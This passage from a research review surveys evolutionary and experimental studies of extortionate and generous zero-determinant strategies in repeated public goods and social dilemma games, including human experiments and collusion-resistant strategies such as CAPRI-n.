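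The same study also examined a single player with a fixed strategy whose co-players adapt. This player earned the most with Proportional Tit-for-Tat. In small groups, the co-players of a fair, generous or extortionate player often became cooperative. In groups of eight, the co-players ended up with much the same mix of strategies whether the player was fair, generous or extortionate, or never contributed. A fair player raises a co-player's return on one contributed unit from r/n to r/(n−1). At r = 2, the return rises from 0.50 to 0.67 in a group of four, but only from 0.25 to 0.29 in a group of eight.

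### When any memory-one strategy can appear

*Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* also let players try any memory-one strategy, because testing only five strategies chosen in advance could be misleading. Newcomers arrived one at a time, each with 2n probabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1. Each newcomer's strategy either took over the population of 100 or disappeared before the next newcomer arrived. Each run included ten million newcomers, with r = 2.4.

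Average payoffs were close to the maximum of 1.4 in small groups and dropped sharply in larger ones. To see which strategies were responsible, the study measured how much time the population spent among the 1% of memory-one strategies closest to each one. For a strategy with no advantage, this share would be about 1%. The generous strategy exceeded this only in small groups, while always withholding and extortion became more successful as groups grew.

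Although Win-Stay Lose-Shift was absent from the first experiment, the population spent more than 20% of its time near it in groups of fewer than five and 12% in groups of seven. Cooperation in these simulations therefore depended heavily on a strategy outside the ZD family. The equilibrium condition still held, since 2.4 is above the required 1.75, so it cannot explain the decline in larger groups. Win-Stay Lose-Shift remained stable against a single deviator but still lost ground to selfish strategies.

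Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas*, independently saw this strategy, which they call All-or-None, emerge when players could choose any rule for reacting to the previous round. In their model it continued to do well in larger groups if r grew in proportion to n, so that each contributor got back the same share of a contribution. Some joint projects may similarly become more productive as more people take part, but a shared fishery or pasture does not.

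### Larger groups and larger populations

Higher productivity helps generous ZD strategies less. Chen, Wu and Wang (2021), in *Evolutionary dynamics of zero-determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer games*, kept r/n at 0.75, so r rose from 1.5 in pairs to 7.5 in groups of ten. Large groups had much more to gain from cooperation than in the earlier study, but generosity still collapsed in them.

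Part of the explanation is that r does not appear in the condition on the slope. Chen and colleagues extended the two-player analysis of gradual change to groups of any size and found that the slope again stays constant while the baseline moves. They describe strategies by a weight w = 1/(s(n−1)), where s is the slope, and the baseline rises if w < 1/(n−2). This is equivalent to s > (n−2)/(n−1), the same boundary as in the equilibrium proof. A population drifts towards generosity if the slope is above this boundary and towards extortion if it is below. With two players the boundary is zero, which matches the earlier result that any positive slope leads to generosity.

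A strategy can pass this test and still lose in direct competition. Chen and colleagues pitted generous players with a slope of about 0.91 against unconditional defectors in games where players occasionally made mistakes. The generous players became dominant once the population reached 3 for games played in pairs, 5 for groups of three and 12 for groups of five. In groups of ten, defectors eliminated them at every population size from 10 to 1,000, even though 0.91 is above the boundary of 8/9.

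The payoffs when players make no mistakes explain most of this. In a group of five, a defector among four generous players earns 1.74, which is 1.01 less than the 2.75 from full cooperation. In a group of ten, a defector among nine generous players earns 6.29, only 0.21 less than the 6.50 from full cooperation. In the larger group, a player earns more by being generous than by defecting only if at least six of the other nine are generous. Generous players in groups of ten can therefore keep defection from spreading when there is a single defector, but generosity cannot spread once defectors are common.

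Extortioners, by contrast, did better in larger groups. When groups were small, they prevailed against unconditional cooperators only in very small populations, but when groups had ten members, they prevailed in populations of every size. Extortion had helped small groups escape from defection, but it was one of the states in which large groups got stuck.

Chen and colleagues reached similar results when any memory-one strategy could compete. They counted how many random newcomers a population could resist before one took over, and how often a strategy could take over populations using 100,000 random alternatives. Generous strategies did well on both tests in groups of up to five and badly in groups of ten. Mildly generous strategies did better than strongly generous ones, and harsher extortion did better than milder extortion. The runs with groups of ten were possible because the team combined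 equivalent outcomes, which reduces the 1,024 possible outcomes of a round to at most 60 when players use only two strategies between them.

A large population helps cooperation, and Stewart and Plotkin (2016) illustrate why in *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation* with the extreme case of a whole population playing in one group. There, a strategy spreads whenever its user earns more than the others, even if everyone earns less than before. Generous players always let a free rider earn more than they do, so only strategies resembling Tit-for-Tat can be robust, and mistakes undermine those. If the population is much larger than the group, a free rider competes mainly with people in other, fully cooperative groups, and robust cooperative strategies exist for groups of any size.

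That result is compatible with the simulations by Chen and colleagues, although it sounds more optimistic. Stewart and Plotkin considered all strategies, including those that punish particular outcomes in ways a linear ZD rule cannot. They also distinguished between whether robust cooperative strategies exist and how common they are. As groups grew, a smaller share of cooperative strategies and a larger share of defecting ones could resist invasion, so populations spent more time defecting.

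Players who remember more rounds can punish occasional free riding more effectively, which makes a larger share of cooperative strategies robust. In one simulation, memory length could evolve in a population of ten with r = 1.2. When the players interacted in pairs, memory grew steadily and cooperation replaced defection. When all ten played together, memory reached only two rounds after 50,000 generations and defection stayed dominant. Murase and Baek (2021), in *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, construct a cooperative equilibrium strategy that tolerates errors in groups of any size n, but it requires players to remember the last 2n − 1 rounds, or thirteen rounds for a group of seven.

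### Extortion in overlapping groups

People do cooperate in large groups, so the simulated models seem to omit something that helps them do so. *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* suggests three possibilities: alliances, central institutions, and separate dealings between pairs of group members. Each brings burdens of its own that somebody must be willing to bear.

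Shen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks*, placed 2,000 players in a fixed hypernetwork, a network in which each link joins a whole group instead of a pair. All groups were the same size, but a few players belonged to many groups and most to only a few. Within each group, every member played a separate two-person game with every other member.

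In that game, a cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b. Players chose among always cooperating, always defecting and extorting. With b = 2, c = 1 and an extortion factor of 2, an extortioner earns 1.2 against a cooperator, who earns 0.6. Players added up their payoffs from all their groups and sometimes copied a neighbour who had earned more.

Extortioners survived alongside cooperators, whereas they tend to disappear in large populations where everyone can meet everyone. With only cooperators and defectors, cooperation almost vanished for b below 2. Adding extortioners raised it considerably, and some cooperators survived even at b = 3 with an extortion factor of 4. Shen and colleagues attribute this to cooperators and extortioners both profiting when paired, while pairs without a cooperator earn nothing. With b at most 1.4 and an extortion factor of 1.5, however,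 cooperators eventually replaced everyone else.

Cooperation became less common as b increased, which is surprising because a larger b also makes mutual cooperation more rewarding. Shen and colleagues treat b mainly as the temptation to defect. Their model has no generous strategy, so we cannot tell from it whether extortion would lead to generosity in a hypernetwork as it does in pairs.

Increasing group size from three to six reduced cooperation and increased extortion, in line with the public goods studies. But the cause must be partly different, because here, unlike in a public goods game, an extortioner can defect against a defector and still cooperate with others in the same group. Larger groups therefore mainly give each player more opponents. Shen and colleagues leave the public goods game in hypernetworks to future research.

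## Experiments with people facing extortion, 2014 to 2026

Simulated players adopt whatever strategy earns more, so they accept an extortioner's terms if they earn more by accepting. People may notice that the terms are unequal and refuse them, even if they earn less by refusing. The first experiments on this used the two-player game, where a person has no fellow outsiders to rely on.

### People against computer programs

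Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had 60 biology students in Kiel and Hamburg play 60 rounds of the prisoner’s dilemma for money. Mutual cooperation paid each player €0.30 per round and mutual defection €0.10. If only one player defected, the defector got €0.50 and the cooperator got nothing. Each student played against one of four ZD programs, but the instructions mentioned neither a computer opponent nor the number of rounds.

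A student could earn the most against each of the four programs by always cooperating. The last column of the table shows what each program would have earned if the student had done so.

| Program | Slope | Students | Program's actual payoff per round | Program's payoff if the student always cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | 1/3 | 16 | €0.192 | €0.373 |
| Mildly extortionate | 2/3 | 14 | €0.208 | €0.331 |
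| Mildly generous | 2/3 | 14 | €0.235 | €0.300 |
| Strongly generous | 1/3 | 16 | €0.237 | €0.300 |

The extortionate programs earned more than the students they faced. The strongly extortionate one averaged €0.192, compared with the students' €0.128. But the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones, because students cooperated with generous programs in 67.7% of rounds and with extortionate programs in only 34.2%. Between the first ten rounds and the last ten, cooperation with generous programs rose from 53% to 76%. Cooperation with extortionate programs rose only from 30% to 40%, which could be due to chance. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortionate program never cooperated.

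A student who cooperated ten percentage points less with the strongly extortionate program lost about €0.011 per round and cost the program about €0.029. Hilbe and colleagues interpret this as costly punishment, in which people pay to make somebody else lose more. In a questionnaire, more than half of the students said that equality had influenced their decisions.

A simpler habit, reciprocity, could explain much of the gap. Students cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0% of the time after it had defected. If every student had followed these two averages regardless of the program, they would have cooperated in about 63% of rounds with generous programs and 37% with extortionate ones. That gap is roughly three quarters of the observed one. The extortionate programs defected in the first round and never cooperated after mutual defection, so students had little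 cooperation to reciprocate.

Fairness may still play a part, since people may reciprocate because they want fair outcomes. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*. They found that a model in which people change strategy only to raise their own payoff could not explain the students' behaviour when the most profitable choice was also unfair.

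Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, suspected two other causes. Sixty rounds might be too few to learn how a partly random opponent responds, and people might resist because they believe they are playing against a person. The team recruited 256 students at Zhejiang University, who were split into eight treatments of 32. Each student played against one of the two programs with a slope of 1/3, for at least 60 or at least 500 rounds, and half of the students knew that their opponent was a computer program.

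| | At least 60 rounds | At least 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Students knew about the computer | No significant difference | Extortion earned more |
| Students did not know | Generosity earned more | Generosity earned more, by a wider margin |

In the one combination where extortion won, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points per round and the generous program 2.26, on the conventional scale where mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points. Students cooperated with the extortionate program in 68% of rounds and with the generous program in 65%. Cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56% in the first hundred rounds to 76% in the last hundred, and the program averaged 3.13 points in the last 60 rounds. The payoff relations that the programs enforced imply that students earned about 1.65 points per round against the extortionate program and 2.75 against the generous one.

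Students who did not know they were playing against a computer became less cooperative with the extortionate program over the 500 rounds. A longer game helps people find the most profitable reply, but it also gives them more chances to retaliate against an opponent they hope to change.

Students learned from the words "fixed computer program" in the instructions that no person would profit from the unequal split and that refusing could not change the opponent's strategy. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these two facts, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would yield as much to a human with a fixed strategy. Knowing that an opponent is a machine doesn't generally make people more cooperative. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* cites work by Sandoval and colleagues in which people cooperated less with robots but reciprocated just as much.

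### When people extort one another

Unlike a program, a person who extorts might relent. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, paired 102 students in Kiel for 49 rounds with the same money payoffs. Fifteen pairs played the ordinary game. In another 18, one randomly chosen player could win a €10 bonus by earning at least 10% more than the partner. In the last 18, either player could win it.

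Players cooperated in 55% of rounds without the bonus and 35% in both versions with it. With the bonus, mutual defection rose from 24% of rounds to about 45%, and average earnings fell from €0.231 per round to €0.19. At that rate, a player earned about €9.30 in the whole game, less than the bonus alone. When only one player in each pair was eligible for the bonus, 10 of the 18 eligible players reached the required lead, compared with two of their partners.

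Becks and Milinski identified 19 players in the bonus treatments whose play resembled extortion, and nine in the ordinary game whose play resembled generosity. The extortioners earned less from the game itself than the generous players, and earned more overall only because of the bonus. Their partners often defected in protest, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative. The extortioners were selected partly for their 10% lead, so that lead is not evidence that their strategy worked. Becks and Milinski acknowledge that the behaviour was not strict extortion in Press and Dyson's sense.

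Extortion can also be profitable without a bonus if one player has more power. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016), one player in each group played separate prisoner's dilemmas with two partners for 60 rounds. In 29 groups, this player could replace one partner every ten rounds with a fourth person, who earned nothing while waiting. The other 17 groups had no such option.

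Thirteen of the 29 players who could replace their partners extorted them, compared with one of the 17 who could not. To count as an extortioner, a player had to cooperate at least 10% less than the partners while still making cooperation worthwhile for them. The thirteen extortioners earned €0.271 per interaction and their partners €0.161, while players who could replace partners but did not extort them earned €0.221. Players with this power replaced 51% of the partners who had cooperated in half of the rounds or fewer, but only 17% of the others. A contributor to a public good has no such way to punish one person without hurting the rest.

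Whether extortion succeeds also depends on what the other side can observe. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* reports a trust game in which only one of the two roles could profit from cooperating less than fully, and partners changed every round. None of the 27 people in that role earned more than mutual cooperation would have paid when partners saw only their last move, but 10 of 29 did when partners saw how often they had cooperated so far. A partner who sees only a single defection cannot tell whether the player cooperates three times out of four or never.

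These results fit together if people dislike unequal terms but resist them less when resistance is useless or means a large loss. In the 2014 experiment, the opponent seemed likely to be human and so might have relented. Resistance could not change the play of an opponent known to be a program, and a powerful player could replace anyone who resisted. A bonus for coming out ahead encourages extortion differently, by making up for what the extortioner loses when the partner resists. The samples are small and consist of students, so the experiments are better evidence of which conditions encourage extortion than of how common it is outside the laboratory.

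### A group game with a target

Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) ran the main group experiment, reported in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*. They recruited 630 students from five German universities for a collective-risk social dilemma, a game modelled on climate negotiations. In the basic version, each of six players starts with €40 and puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the group collects €120, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses it. The fair share is €20 per player.

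Resisting extortion costs more when the group has a target to reach than in the public goods game, where withholding always raises a player's own payoff in that round. Suppose the group is €2 short of the target in the last round and a player has €18 left. Paying the missing €2 secures €16. Refusing leaves a 10% chance of keeping €18, worth €1.80 on average. Each player would still prefer somebody else to pay.

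If one player gives nothing, the other five can fully compensate and reach the target by giving €24 each, which leaves each of them €16. If two give nothing, the other four have to give €30 each and keep €10. If three give nothing, the other three would have to give all of their €40, so they would do better to give nothing and have a 10% chance of keeping it.

Milinski and colleagues ran three treatments with 15 groups each:

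- Six players decided for themselves, with a target of €120.
- Eighteen players decided for themselves, with a target of €360.
- Eighteen players formed six "countries" of three. One representative per country decided how much of its joint €120 to contribute, putting in €0, €6 or €12 per round, and the target was again €360.

Each group played three games and received new money for each. The computer chose the first representatives at random. After the first and second games, the three members of each country, who had seen what all six representatives contributed, voted to keep their representative or elect another member. In 11 of the 15 groups, they could also read short pledges from each member on how they would play if elected. The candidate with a majority won, and in the 9% of elections without a majority, the computer picked the winner at random.

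### How Milinski and colleagues identified extortion

The paper first extends ZD strategies to this game. An extortionate ZD player contributes a fixed fraction s of the co-players' average contribution in the previous round, so over many rounds the player's total comes to about s times their average total. With s = 1/2, a group of six would reach the target if the extortioner gave about €10.90 and the others €21.80 each. The extortioner would keep about €29.10 and each of the others €18.20.

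Milinski and colleagues prove that the co-players' best collective reply to such a player is to reach the target, if s is not too small. With the numbers in the experiment, this is true even if s is zero. Co-players therefore have an incentive to compensate for someone who never contributes, as well as for an extortioner who responds to others.

The team did not look for this exact rule in the data, but classified players as selfish if they gave less than the fair share and fair otherwise. They then tested whether selfish players earned more than the others, whether fair players made up the missing contributions, and whether selfish players behaved consistently from game to game.

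Higher earnings are weak evidence of extortion, because anyone who gives less keeps more whenever the group succeeds. Counting the groups that made up the deficit adds little, because when selfish players leave a deficit, the group can reach the target only if fair players cover it. Better evidence comes from whether fair players gave more when the deficit was larger, and how their contributions changed with experience.

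### What the groups contributed and earned

Selfish players appeared in all but one of the 135 games. In one six-player group, three selfish players gave €44 between them instead of €60, and the three fair players gave €76. The selfish players kept €25.33 each on average and the fair players €14.67. In another group, five selfish players gave €80 instead of €100. The only fair player gave €22, and the group missed the target by €18.

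The table shows in how many of the 15 groups in each treatment the fair players covered the whole deficit.

| Treatment | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six players | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| Eighteen players | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Six representatives | 4 | 9 | 10 |

In the second and third games with six players, and in the third game with representatives, fair players gave more in groups with larger deficits. In the groups of eighteen, their contributions were not related to the deficit. Across all treatments, fair players' contributions rose over the three games, while selfish players' contributions did not change significantly. Both types earned more as groups became more successful, and selfish players' lead in earnings grew.

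This pattern suggests that fair players learned to accept an unequal split. They may also have learned how much it took to reach the target, whoever was in their group. Almost every group contained selfish players, so the experiment has no comparison with groups that had none. When Milinski and colleagues conclude that extortion helps avert the simulated disaster, they compare extortioners with hypothetical selfish players who do not encourage others to contribute.

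The evidence for consistency is stronger. Individual contributions correlated from game to game, and selfish representatives who won re-election remained selfish in 34 of 42 cases. In the third game, selfish representatives gave more in later rounds than in earlier ones, as fair representatives did. This is compatible with a strategy that responds to others, but it doesn't show that selfish players controlled anyone's payoff.

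Milinski and colleagues suggest that people tolerated extortion more in the group game than in the two-player game because resisting it put their entire payoff at risk. The payoffs support this explanation. A student who always defected against the strongly extortionate program got about €0.10 per round, roughly half the €0.19 available from full cooperation. With one complete free rider in a group of six, the other five can keep €16 each by compensating but expect only €4 each if they all contribute nothing.

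### Elections and selfish representatives

Selfish players were most common among the representatives, partly because people played differently when they acted for others. In the first game, when the computer chose the representatives at random, they contributed less relative to the target than six people who played only for themselves. The two groups faced the same strategic situation, except that each representative decided for two other people, who were watching.

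The elections reinforced this tendency. The representatives whom voters kept after the first game had contributed less than those they replaced. After the second game, this difference was no longer significant, but voters favoured candidates who pledged to give less than the others or less than the fair share. People who wrote such pledges voted for candidates with similar pledges 71% of the time, and people who pledged to be fair voted for fair candidates 79% of the time. Representatives largely kept their pledges.

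Choosing a representative created a second social dilemma. A country earned more with a selfish representative than with a fair one, but only if other countries compensated. When many countries choose selfish representatives, they all become less likely to reach the target. Over the three games, groups with representatives contributed less relative to the target than groups of six individuals. Even selfish representatives earned less per person represented than selfish players in the six-player groups.

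### How far a representative resembles an alliance

A representative makes three people act as one, as in a synchronized alliance. Every member of a country contributes the same amount in each round and receives a third of what remains, so no member can secretly withhold money. Six countries of three people play the same game as six individuals who each have three times the money. The theory of alliances gives a similar result for the public goods game, where three synchronized allies among eighteen players can enforce the same payoff relations as one player among six.

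But a ZD alliance commits to a rule before the game starts, whereas a representative can change strategy at any time and the members can only vote afterwards. All eighteen players in the experiment belonged to a country, so there were no independent outsiders. A group often had several selfish representatives, but they had no way to agree on a joint strategy. The treatment therefore resembles six small alliances facing one another, none of them bound to a particular strategy.

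Coordinating through representatives may have helped large groups. By the third game, groups of representatives covered the deficit ten times out of 15, compared with seven times for groups of eighteen individuals, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The theory also assumes that coordination changes what allies can enforce without changing what they want, an assumption that doesn't fit representatives well. In *Delegation and public pressure in a threshold public goods game*, İriş, Lee and Tavoni (2019) divided twelve people into four teams, and each team elected a delegate to play one-shot games with a contribution threshold. Contributions fell when the two other team members could recommend an amount, because delegates gave more weight to the lower recommendation. An elected delegate may therefore follow the team's least cooperative member instead of a strategy the whole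 team would have chosen.

### Later group experiments

In *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, Milinski and Innocenti (2026) later repeated the six-player game with 540 students in Nottingham. They gave each player £40 and set each group a target of £120. Thirty groups played the basic game. In the other sixty, each player lost money if the group was behind schedule after rounds 2, 4, 6 or 8. The loss was £1 each time in half of these groups and rose from £1 to £16 in the rest. These losses made little difference to how many groups reached the final target.

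Milinski and Innocenti call any player who gave less than £20 an extortioner. This definition covered 190 of the 540 players (35%). Fair players gave more when their group contained more extortioners, but they could rarely cover the deficit when there were four or five. In one exception, a group with four extortioners reached the target because its two fair players gave £40 and £28, which left the first with nothing.

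This definition is much broader than the one in ZD theory because it includes a player who gives £18 regardless of what others do. Players' first-round choices also correlated strongly with their total contributions, which suggests a fixed habit more than a response to the group. The Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* (2026) describes extortioners as a fixed type whom others cannot discipline. But fair players in this game could discipline them only by letting the group miss the target, at great cost to themselves.

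Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) tested another form of delegation in this game by having people program artificial delegates (*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*).

No published experiment appears to have tested a ZD alliance against human outsiders. Computer programs could play the allies, as they played the extortioner in the two-player experiments. In the group of seven with r = 3, two outsiders who understood the returns and cared only about money would contribute alongside five fair allies but withhold alongside five extortionate ones with a slope of 0.85. People who cared about fairness might respond more strongly to the difference, or might withhold in both cases if they didn't trust each other to contribute. The two-player experiments don't show which would happen, because each person faced the program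 alone.

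## Strategies that withstand a colluding group, 2019 to 2021

Outsiders who expect to face an alliance can choose strategies that leave the allies nothing to gain by acting together. Two teams have designed such strategies for the repeated public goods game. Li and Hao (2019), in *Cooperation Enforcement and Collusion Resistance in Repeated Public Goods Games*, looked for memory-one strategies that let one player limit what everyone else earns. Murase and Baek looked for a strategy that keeps a group cooperating despite mistakes and ensures that its user never earns less than any other player.

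### A limit on every co-player's payoff

Li and Hao call a memory-one strategy cooperation-enforcing if it meets three conditions:

- Its user contributes in the first round.
- Its user contributes after every round of full cooperation.
- In the long run, either all players earn the full-cooperation payoff or every co-player earns less than that.

The third condition applies to each co-player separately, whereas a ZD strategy in the public goods game controls only the co-players' average payoff. In the group of seven with r = 4 and c = 1, full cooperation gives each player 3. Suppose five players always contribute and a sixth never does. If the seventh uses proportional Tit-for-Tat and so contributes in five rounds out of six, the free rider gets 3.33, more than under full cooperation. If the seventh permanently stops contributing, the free rider gets 2.86, less than under full cooperation.

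Even permanent withholding is not enough if r is too low. A free rider with n − 2 contributing co-players gets at least r(n−2)/n, whatever the remaining player does. This is less than the full-cooperation payoff of r − 1 only if

r > n/2

In the group of seven, r must therefore be above 3.5. At r = 3, the free rider gets at least 2.14, more than the 2 it would get under full cooperation, so no strategy can enforce the limit alone, however long its memory. In a group of a hundred, r must exceed 50. Li and Hao note that economists commonly set r between 0.3n and 0.75n in experiments, so the condition excludes the lower part of that range.

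When r is above n/2, the proof that the limit holds uses Akin's lemma:

1. A co-player earns more than r − 1 only in rounds when that co-player alone withholds.
2. After such a round, the strategy's user stops contributing with some positive probability.
3. By Akin's lemma, the user resumes contributing as often as they stop, in the long run. The free rider's profitable rounds can therefore recur only as often as the user resumes.
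4. Li and Hao set upper limits on the probabilities of resuming. These keep the user withholding for long enough that the free rider loses more than the profitable rounds brought in.

In the group of seven with r = 4, a lone free rider earns 0.43 more than the full-cooperation payoff in a round when all the others contribute. When the strategy's user also withholds, the free rider earns 0.14 less than that payoff, so the user must withhold for more than three rounds on average after each round in which the free rider profits. As r falls towards 3.5, the free rider's loss per round shrinks towards zero, and the user can hardly ever resume contributing while the other five continue to contribute.

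When the player using the strategy withholds its contribution, both the free rider and the five remaining contributors lose. The contributors' payoffs fall from 2.43 to 1.86, while the player's own payoff rises from 2.43 to 2.86.

### Grim and Win-Stay Lose-Shift

Grim is cooperation-enforcing whenever r is above n/2, because its user never resumes cooperating after a defection. The same threshold applies to Win-Stay Lose-Shift in groups of three or more, while in pairs it needs r above 4/3. With seven players, Win-Stay Lose-Shift is an equilibrium at r = 1.75, where all six other players punish a free rider, but a lone user needs r above 3.5 to enforce cooperation.

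Li and Hao's corollary on Win-Stay Lose-Shift defines it as the strict threshold version of Tit-for-Tat, although its bound fits the usual Win-Stay Lose-Shift rule. In groups of three or more, both rules meet the conditions when r is above n/2.

As a numerical check, Li and Hao matched a Win-Stay Lose-Shift player against 100,000 random pairs of memory-one strategies in a three-player game with r = 2. Neither co-player ever earned more than the full-cooperation payoff of 1.

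If everyone uses a cooperation-enforcing strategy, nobody can gain by deviating, so full cooperation is a Nash equilibrium. Li and Hao also claim that the equilibrium is subgame perfect, meaning the strategies remain best replies after any history of play, but two-player Tit-for-Tat is a counterexample. It meets their conditions, but after a single defection two Tit-for-Tat players take turns defecting, and either would earn more by forgiving the other.

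### The collusion theorem

Li and Hao then consider m players who collude, of whom k still contribute. Each of the m − k withheld contributions saves the group 1 and costs each of its m members r/n. Compared with full cooperation, the colluders' average payoff changes by

(m − k)(n − mr)/(mn)

When r is above n/2 and m is at least 2, mr is larger than n, so the colluders' average payoff falls unless they all contribute. In the three-player game with r = 2, for example, two colluders who take turns withholding average 0.83 instead of 1.

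This calculation is weak evidence for the strategies it is meant to support. It assumes that the other n − m players contribute in every round, so the result would be the same if they contributed unconditionally and never punished anyone. The colluders lose because r is high. A coalition gains by contributing together once it has more than n/r members, and when r is above n/2, any two players are enough.

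The conclusion is nevertheless correct and follows directly from the definition. If even one player uses a cooperation-enforcing strategy, no co-player can earn more than r − 1, so no group of co-players can average more than that, however they coordinate.

A colluding group is easier to stop than a lone free rider. If m colluders withhold and one Grim player responds by withholding too, each colluder gets at most r(n−m−1)/n, which is less than they would get from full cooperation if r is above n/(m+1). In the group of seven with r = 3, two colluders get at most 1.71 each, so a single Grim player makes their collusion unprofitable but cannot do the same to one free rider. When r is lower, even a pair can profit from colluding. In the earlier six-player game with r = 1.5, two allies who never contribute can still get 0.75 each against one Grim player and three unconditional contributors, compared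 with 0.5 from full cooperation.

### Opponents who learn

The proofs show that full cooperation is the best outcome any co-player can reach, but not that co-players will reach it. Li and Hao tested whether they would in the three-player game with r = 2, where one player always used Win-Stay Lose-Shift. The reinforcement learners estimated from experience the payoff of each move after each outcome of the previous round. They usually chose the move with the higher estimate and occasionally chose at random. All the games started from full cooperation.

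| The other two players | Result |
|---|---|
| One Win-Stay Lose-Shift player and one learner | The learner soon cooperated |
| Two learners who adapted independently | Cooperation collapsed |
| Two learners who acted as an alliance and knew the first player's strategy | The alliance cooperated |

Li and Hao attribute the collapse to each learner facing a partner whose behaviour keeps changing. The payoffs may also be a cause. If one learner always withholds, the other gets 0.33 by doing the same and −0.33 by always contributing. Mutual withholding is therefore stable between the two learners, even though each would get 1 if both contributed. This is the outsiders' free-rider problem again, and it contradicts the paper's suggestion that one player can establish cooperation simply by adopting such a strategy.

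The alliance's success is weak evidence for the strategy. Two allies in this game get back 1.33 each when both contribute, so they would do better to contribute together even if the third player always contributed or never did. The two learners' joint choice of moves probably mattered more than the declaration of the strategy, which Li and Hao present as part of the solution. The first player's strategy was just as fixed when the learners chose independently and failed.

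### Never earning less than anyone else

A cooperation-enforcing strategy limits what the co-players earn but doesn't prevent them from earning more than the player using it. If neither co-player in the three-player game ever contributes, a Win-Stay Lose-Shift player contributes every other round and averages −0.17, while each co-player averages 0.33.

If nobody makes mistakes, a player can avoid being outscored at any value of r without a long memory. Ueda (2022), in *Unexploitable games and unbeatable strategies*, proves this for Grim and for the strict threshold version of Tit-for-Tat. After the first round, a player using either strategy contributes only if every co-player contributed in the previous round, so in the long run no co-player contributes less often than that player. Since payoffs differ only by what each player contributed, no co-player earns more.

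But in groups of three or more, one mistaken refusal is enough to end cooperation among players who all follow either rule. Murase and Baek therefore ask for two properties together:

- Efficiency: if everyone uses the strategy, the share of rounds with full cooperation approaches 100% as mistakes become rarer.
- Defensibility: when mistakes are vanishingly rare, no co-player earns more than the user in the long run, whatever the co-players do.

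They call a strategy with both properties a friendly rival. If everyone uses one, full cooperation is an equilibrium at any r between 1 and n, because a deviator can neither outscore the others nor raise the group's total payoff. Full cooperation is also an equilibrium over this range when everyone uses proportional Tit-for-Tat.

The same argument applies to a colluding group if everyone outside it is a friendly rival. In the six-player game with r = 1.5, two extortionate allies earned 0.91 each from four unconditional contributors. If those four were friendly rivals, the allies could average no more than the 0.5 that each player gets under full cooperation. A single friendly rival protects only itself. If the other three outsiders always contribute, the two allies can contribute nothing and get 0.75 each. The friendly rival also gets 0.75, and the three contributors lose 0.25 each.

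In a three-player game, a colluding pair leaves only one other player. Kufel, Plaskacz and Zwierzchowska (2017), in *Strong and safe Nash equilibrium in some repeated 3-player games*, had already constructed strategies for this case that depend only on the players' average payoffs so far. If two players deviate together, they cannot raise their combined payoff above what they would get under full cooperation, and neither can outscore the third player by more than a small margin that the third player chooses.

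### Why recovering from mistakes takes memory

Efficiency and defensibility pull against each other, because players who are quick to repair cooperation after a mistake are open to co-players who only pretend to repair it. Murase and Baek (2018), in *Seven rules to avoid the tragedy of the commons*, prove that a friendly rival in a group of three or more must remember at least n rounds. The argument goes roughly as follows:

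1. To avoid exploitation, a friendly rival has to keep withholding while any co-player does. A group stuck in full defection can therefore escape only if at least n − 1 players contribute by mistake.
2. For cooperation to prevail when mistakes are rare, it must be harder to leave full cooperation than full defection. The group therefore has to recover from any n − 1 mistakes.
3. Suppose that players with a memory of only n − 1 rounds could do this. Colluders could then withhold until the remaining player, Alice, withheld as well, and wait until their first defection had dropped out of her memory.
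4. The colluders then behave as if Alice had caused the breakdown by mistake and they were innocent players punishing her for it. Alice cannot tell the difference, so she helps to restore cooperation, and the colluders start again.

The colluders finish each cycle ahead because they withheld first. With one more round of memory, Alice could recognise that the sequence began in full defection and keep withholding.

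For three players, Murase and Baek checked all 1.1 trillion deterministic strategies with a memory of two rounds. About 3.5 million were defensible, but none of these was efficient, and even the best cooperated fully in only about one round out of eight. With three rounds of memory, they found at least 256 strategies that were both defensible and efficient. They could not extend the search to larger groups because the number of strategies grows too quickly.

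### Five rules for groups of any size

For larger groups, Murase and Baek (2021) worked out the strategy by reasoning instead of searching. The strategy, called CAPRI-n after the initials of its rules, has a memory of 2n − 1 rounds and keeps count of how often each player has withheld:

- **Cooperate** if everyone contributed in the last round.
- **Accept** punishment by contributing if you have withheld at least as often as every other player since the last round of full cooperation.
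- **Punish** by withholding if somebody has withheld more often than you since then.
- **Recover** by contributing if you remember no round of full cooperation, but all players except one contributed in the last round.
- **In** all other cases, withhold.

The first three rules apply only while no two players' counts over the remembered rounds differ by n or more.

Suppose Alice, Bob and Charlie all use CAPRI-3 with r = 2, and Alice withholds once by mistake. She gets 1.33 in that round and the others get 0.33. In the next round, Alice contributes while Bob and Charlie withhold, so she gets −0.33 and they get 0.67. Each player has now withheld once and earned 1 over the two rounds, and all three contribute again. Under Win-Stay Lose-Shift, all three would have withheld in the second round, so Alice would have kept her advantage. A player who breaks cooperation on purpose can gain this way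 repeatedly, which is why Win-Stay Lose-Shift is not defensible.

Colluders can break full cooperation with a CAPRI-n player, but that player then withholds contributions until they have made up the difference. If they never do, the last round of full cooperation eventually drops out of the player's memory, and the player keeps withholding contributions.

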